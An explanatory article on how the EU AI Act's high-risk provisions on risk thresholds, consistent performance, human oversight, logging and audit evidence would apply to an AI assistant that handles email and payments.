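### Guarantees and acceptable risk in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the Commission's overview, these include systems for sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. An assistant that handles email and pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, but it would be if the firm also used it to sort job applications. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, which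 uses it.

Five of the Act's articles directly concern rules, testing and records. The table uses the wording in the European Commission's *Article 9*, *Article 12*, *Article 14*, *Article 15* and *Article 26*.

| Article | Level that the firm must justify | Example of a fixed duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | Test before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
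| 12, logging | Traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| 14, human oversight | Measures "commensurate with the risks" | Have two people confirm each remote biometric identification, with some exceptions |
| 15, performance | An "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declare the accuracy in the instructions for use |
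| 26, deployers | "Appropriate" measures to follow the instructions | Keep logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

None of the five requires a guarantee that the system will never cause harm or break a rule. The fixed duties mostly concern what people must do around the system, while the system's own behavior has to reach a level the firm can defend. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* analyzes the whole Act in these terms and proposes matching the strictness of its requirements to how severe and uncertain the risks are.

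This tolerance does not extend to other obligations. If a contract caps payments at €500 a day, a payment of €600 breaches it, even if the remaining risk was acceptable under the AI Act.

### Thresholds set in advance

Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it would cover a rule about job applicants but not normally a spending limit. If the assistant may not reject an applicant without a recruiter's approval, a gate can enforce that rule exactly by blocking any rejection that has no recorded approval. Under the article, providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". A provider that relied on a prompt to enforce such a rule would therefore have trouble arguing that the remaining risk was acceptable, although the article also allows providers to balance the Act's requirements against one another.

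No exact check exists for a rule against recommending the rejection of qualified applicants, so the provider needs what the article calls "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The word "probabilistic" suggests that the legislators expected some failures. Suppose the provider sets a threshold of 1% and tests the system on 300 qualified applicants, who are independent of one another. If the system recommends rejecting two, the observed rate is 0.7%, which is below the threshold, but the 95% Wilson interval extends to 2.4%. The article leaves open which of these figures must be below the threshold, so a careful provider would decide this before the test.

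### Consistent performance

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. "Consistently" refers to levels of performance, so it does not rule out an agent that acts differently each time. A system can keep the same accuracy while its individual outputs vary.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act does not define consistent performance or specify how to measure it. They suggest that low variance in a metric over time could count as consistent performance. For example, one system might be right in 95%, 94% and 96% of cases in three successive months, and another in 99%, 88% and 98%. Both average 95%, but the variance is 0.7 squared percentage points for the first and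 24.7 for the second.

Nolte and colleagues consider some variation unavoidable and expect the permissible amount to depend on the context. Measurement adds further variation. If the firm checks 300 cases a month and the true accuracy stays at 95%, the measured figure will still typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points. A standard for consistency would have to allow for this. It would also have to set a minimum accuracy, because otherwise a system that is right 60% of the time every month would meet it.

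The article appears to set two standards of resilience, since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower duty for attacks, because providers have less control over them. On this reading, a violation caused by an agent's own random variation comes under the stricter standard, while one caused by instructions hidden in an email comes under the milder one. Both standards allow some residual risk. The required level of resilience also depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so a provider has to revisit it as better defenses become available.

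Nolte and colleagues also argue that the article requires providers to assess each component separately and then derive the performance of the whole system. A firm with a gate could assess the model, the judge and the gate this way, and its proof about the gate would clearly belong in the assessment. But it could not simply multiply the components' failure rates because, as Nolte and colleagues recognize, dependencies between components complicate the calculation.

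### People who can stop the system

Article 14 requires human oversight to "prevent or minimise" risks. The people overseeing the system must be able to monitor it, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on its output.

A gate makes a stop button easy to provide. The button can work like rule B, the ban on sending after revocation, so that one press makes the gate refuse every call. Whether the system stops in a safe state depends on the task. An assistant that halts after paying a supplier but before recording the payment leaves the books wrong, and one that halts for two weeks misses the deadline for refund requests.

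A person can override a transfer or an email only before it is sent. Mandl and colleagues compared programming agents in October 2026 and found several arrangements that let a person step in before the agent's action takes effect. OpenAI's Codex asks for approval before any tool call marked as destructive. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate copy of the code and cannot approve its own changes. But people who get frequent requests may approve them without thinking, so an approval step is weak evidence that anyone exercised judgement.

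### Logs and the firms that keep them

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and helping deployers monitor its operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it does not specifically require a record of the rule version, the inputs to a check or the verdict, and it doesn't mention tampering. The sample record for Harlow's invoice is therefore more detailed than the article's wording requires, but a bare list of messages would make a refusal hard to explain.

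Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. As with the rules the firm sets for its assistant, a program can enforce some of the deployer's duties, such as keeping logs for at least six months, but a person has to judge whether there is reason to think the system presents such a risk.

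The duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control. If a web search runs on the model provider's servers, the firm may have only a partial record of it. Six months may also be too short for a dispute that begins a year later. But a log of emails contains personal data, and if the firm keeps everything for longer, data-protection law may require it to delete the log. For old cases, the firm could keep the judge's verdict and a fingerprint of the email without the text. It could then confirm that a copy produced by someone else matches the original, but it could no longer check whether the judge was right.

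### Postponed duties and missing standards

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, there are now two starting dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment
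- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, as listed in Annex I

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives the same dates for deployers' duties.

A provider that follows a harmonized standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognized, is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023. The European standards bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August. According to the Parliament's briefing, the first harmonized standard appeared in October 2026 and the rest are still in development. The published standard covers providers' quality management, so it is unlikely to settle how much variation counts as consistent or what failure rate is acceptable. For now, providers have to choose these figures themselves and be ready to defend them.

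### Controls on paper and in use

Auditors have long distinguished between whether a company's control would achieve its purpose if it worked as described and whether it did work throughout a given period. In audits of firms that provide services to other companies, a type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, and a type 2 report also covers their operation, usually over several months.

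The distinction suits a system in which only some parts vary. An auditor of the email and payments assistant might ask for the following evidence.

| Control | Evidence of good design | Evidence that it worked from July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Gate for the daily limit | A proof or an exhaustive test | No unapproved change to the code; bank statements match the log |
| Judge for personal data | Error rates at the chosen threshold | Employees' review of a random sample of emails, including ones the judge allowed |
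| Automatic reply on day 12 | A test with an overdue request | An answer within 14 days for every request in the mailbox |
| Manager's approval | A named person with authority to refuse | Dated approvals and refusals, each tied to one action |

An auditor checking whether a manager approved payments properly has to examine many approvals, because the manager may be more careful on some days than others. For the gate, one test of each case is enough, provided that the code did not change and the gate was running. But the gate can stop running without anyone noticing. Suppose it lets calls through when it crashes, and it crashes on November 3 and stays down for two days. Its design documents would not show the outage. The auditor would find it by noticing transfers on the bank statement that are missing from the log.

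Firms often have better evidence of how their controls are designed than of how they operate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies point to an organizational chart as if it were human oversight. It recommends keeping evidence of who the named reviewer is, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It adds that most mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy, but many cannot prove that it covers the relevant AI systems.

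InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) describes a Microsoft architecture with nine areas of governance and four functions (policy, control, visibility and proof). The architecture links written policies to enforcement while the system runs, and adds continuous testing, monitoring and audit evidence. For rule A, the policy would be the €500 limit, the control would be the gate, visibility would come from the log, and the proof would be the decision records and the comparison with the bank.

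Linking the functions this way should make it easier to trace a verdict to the policy behind it and to notice a policy that no control enforces. But evidence collected by the same system that enforces the rules can miss whatever that system misses. If the architecture has no connection to the company card, neither its controls nor its audit evidence will cover card payments, and the firm will find them only on the card issuer's statement.
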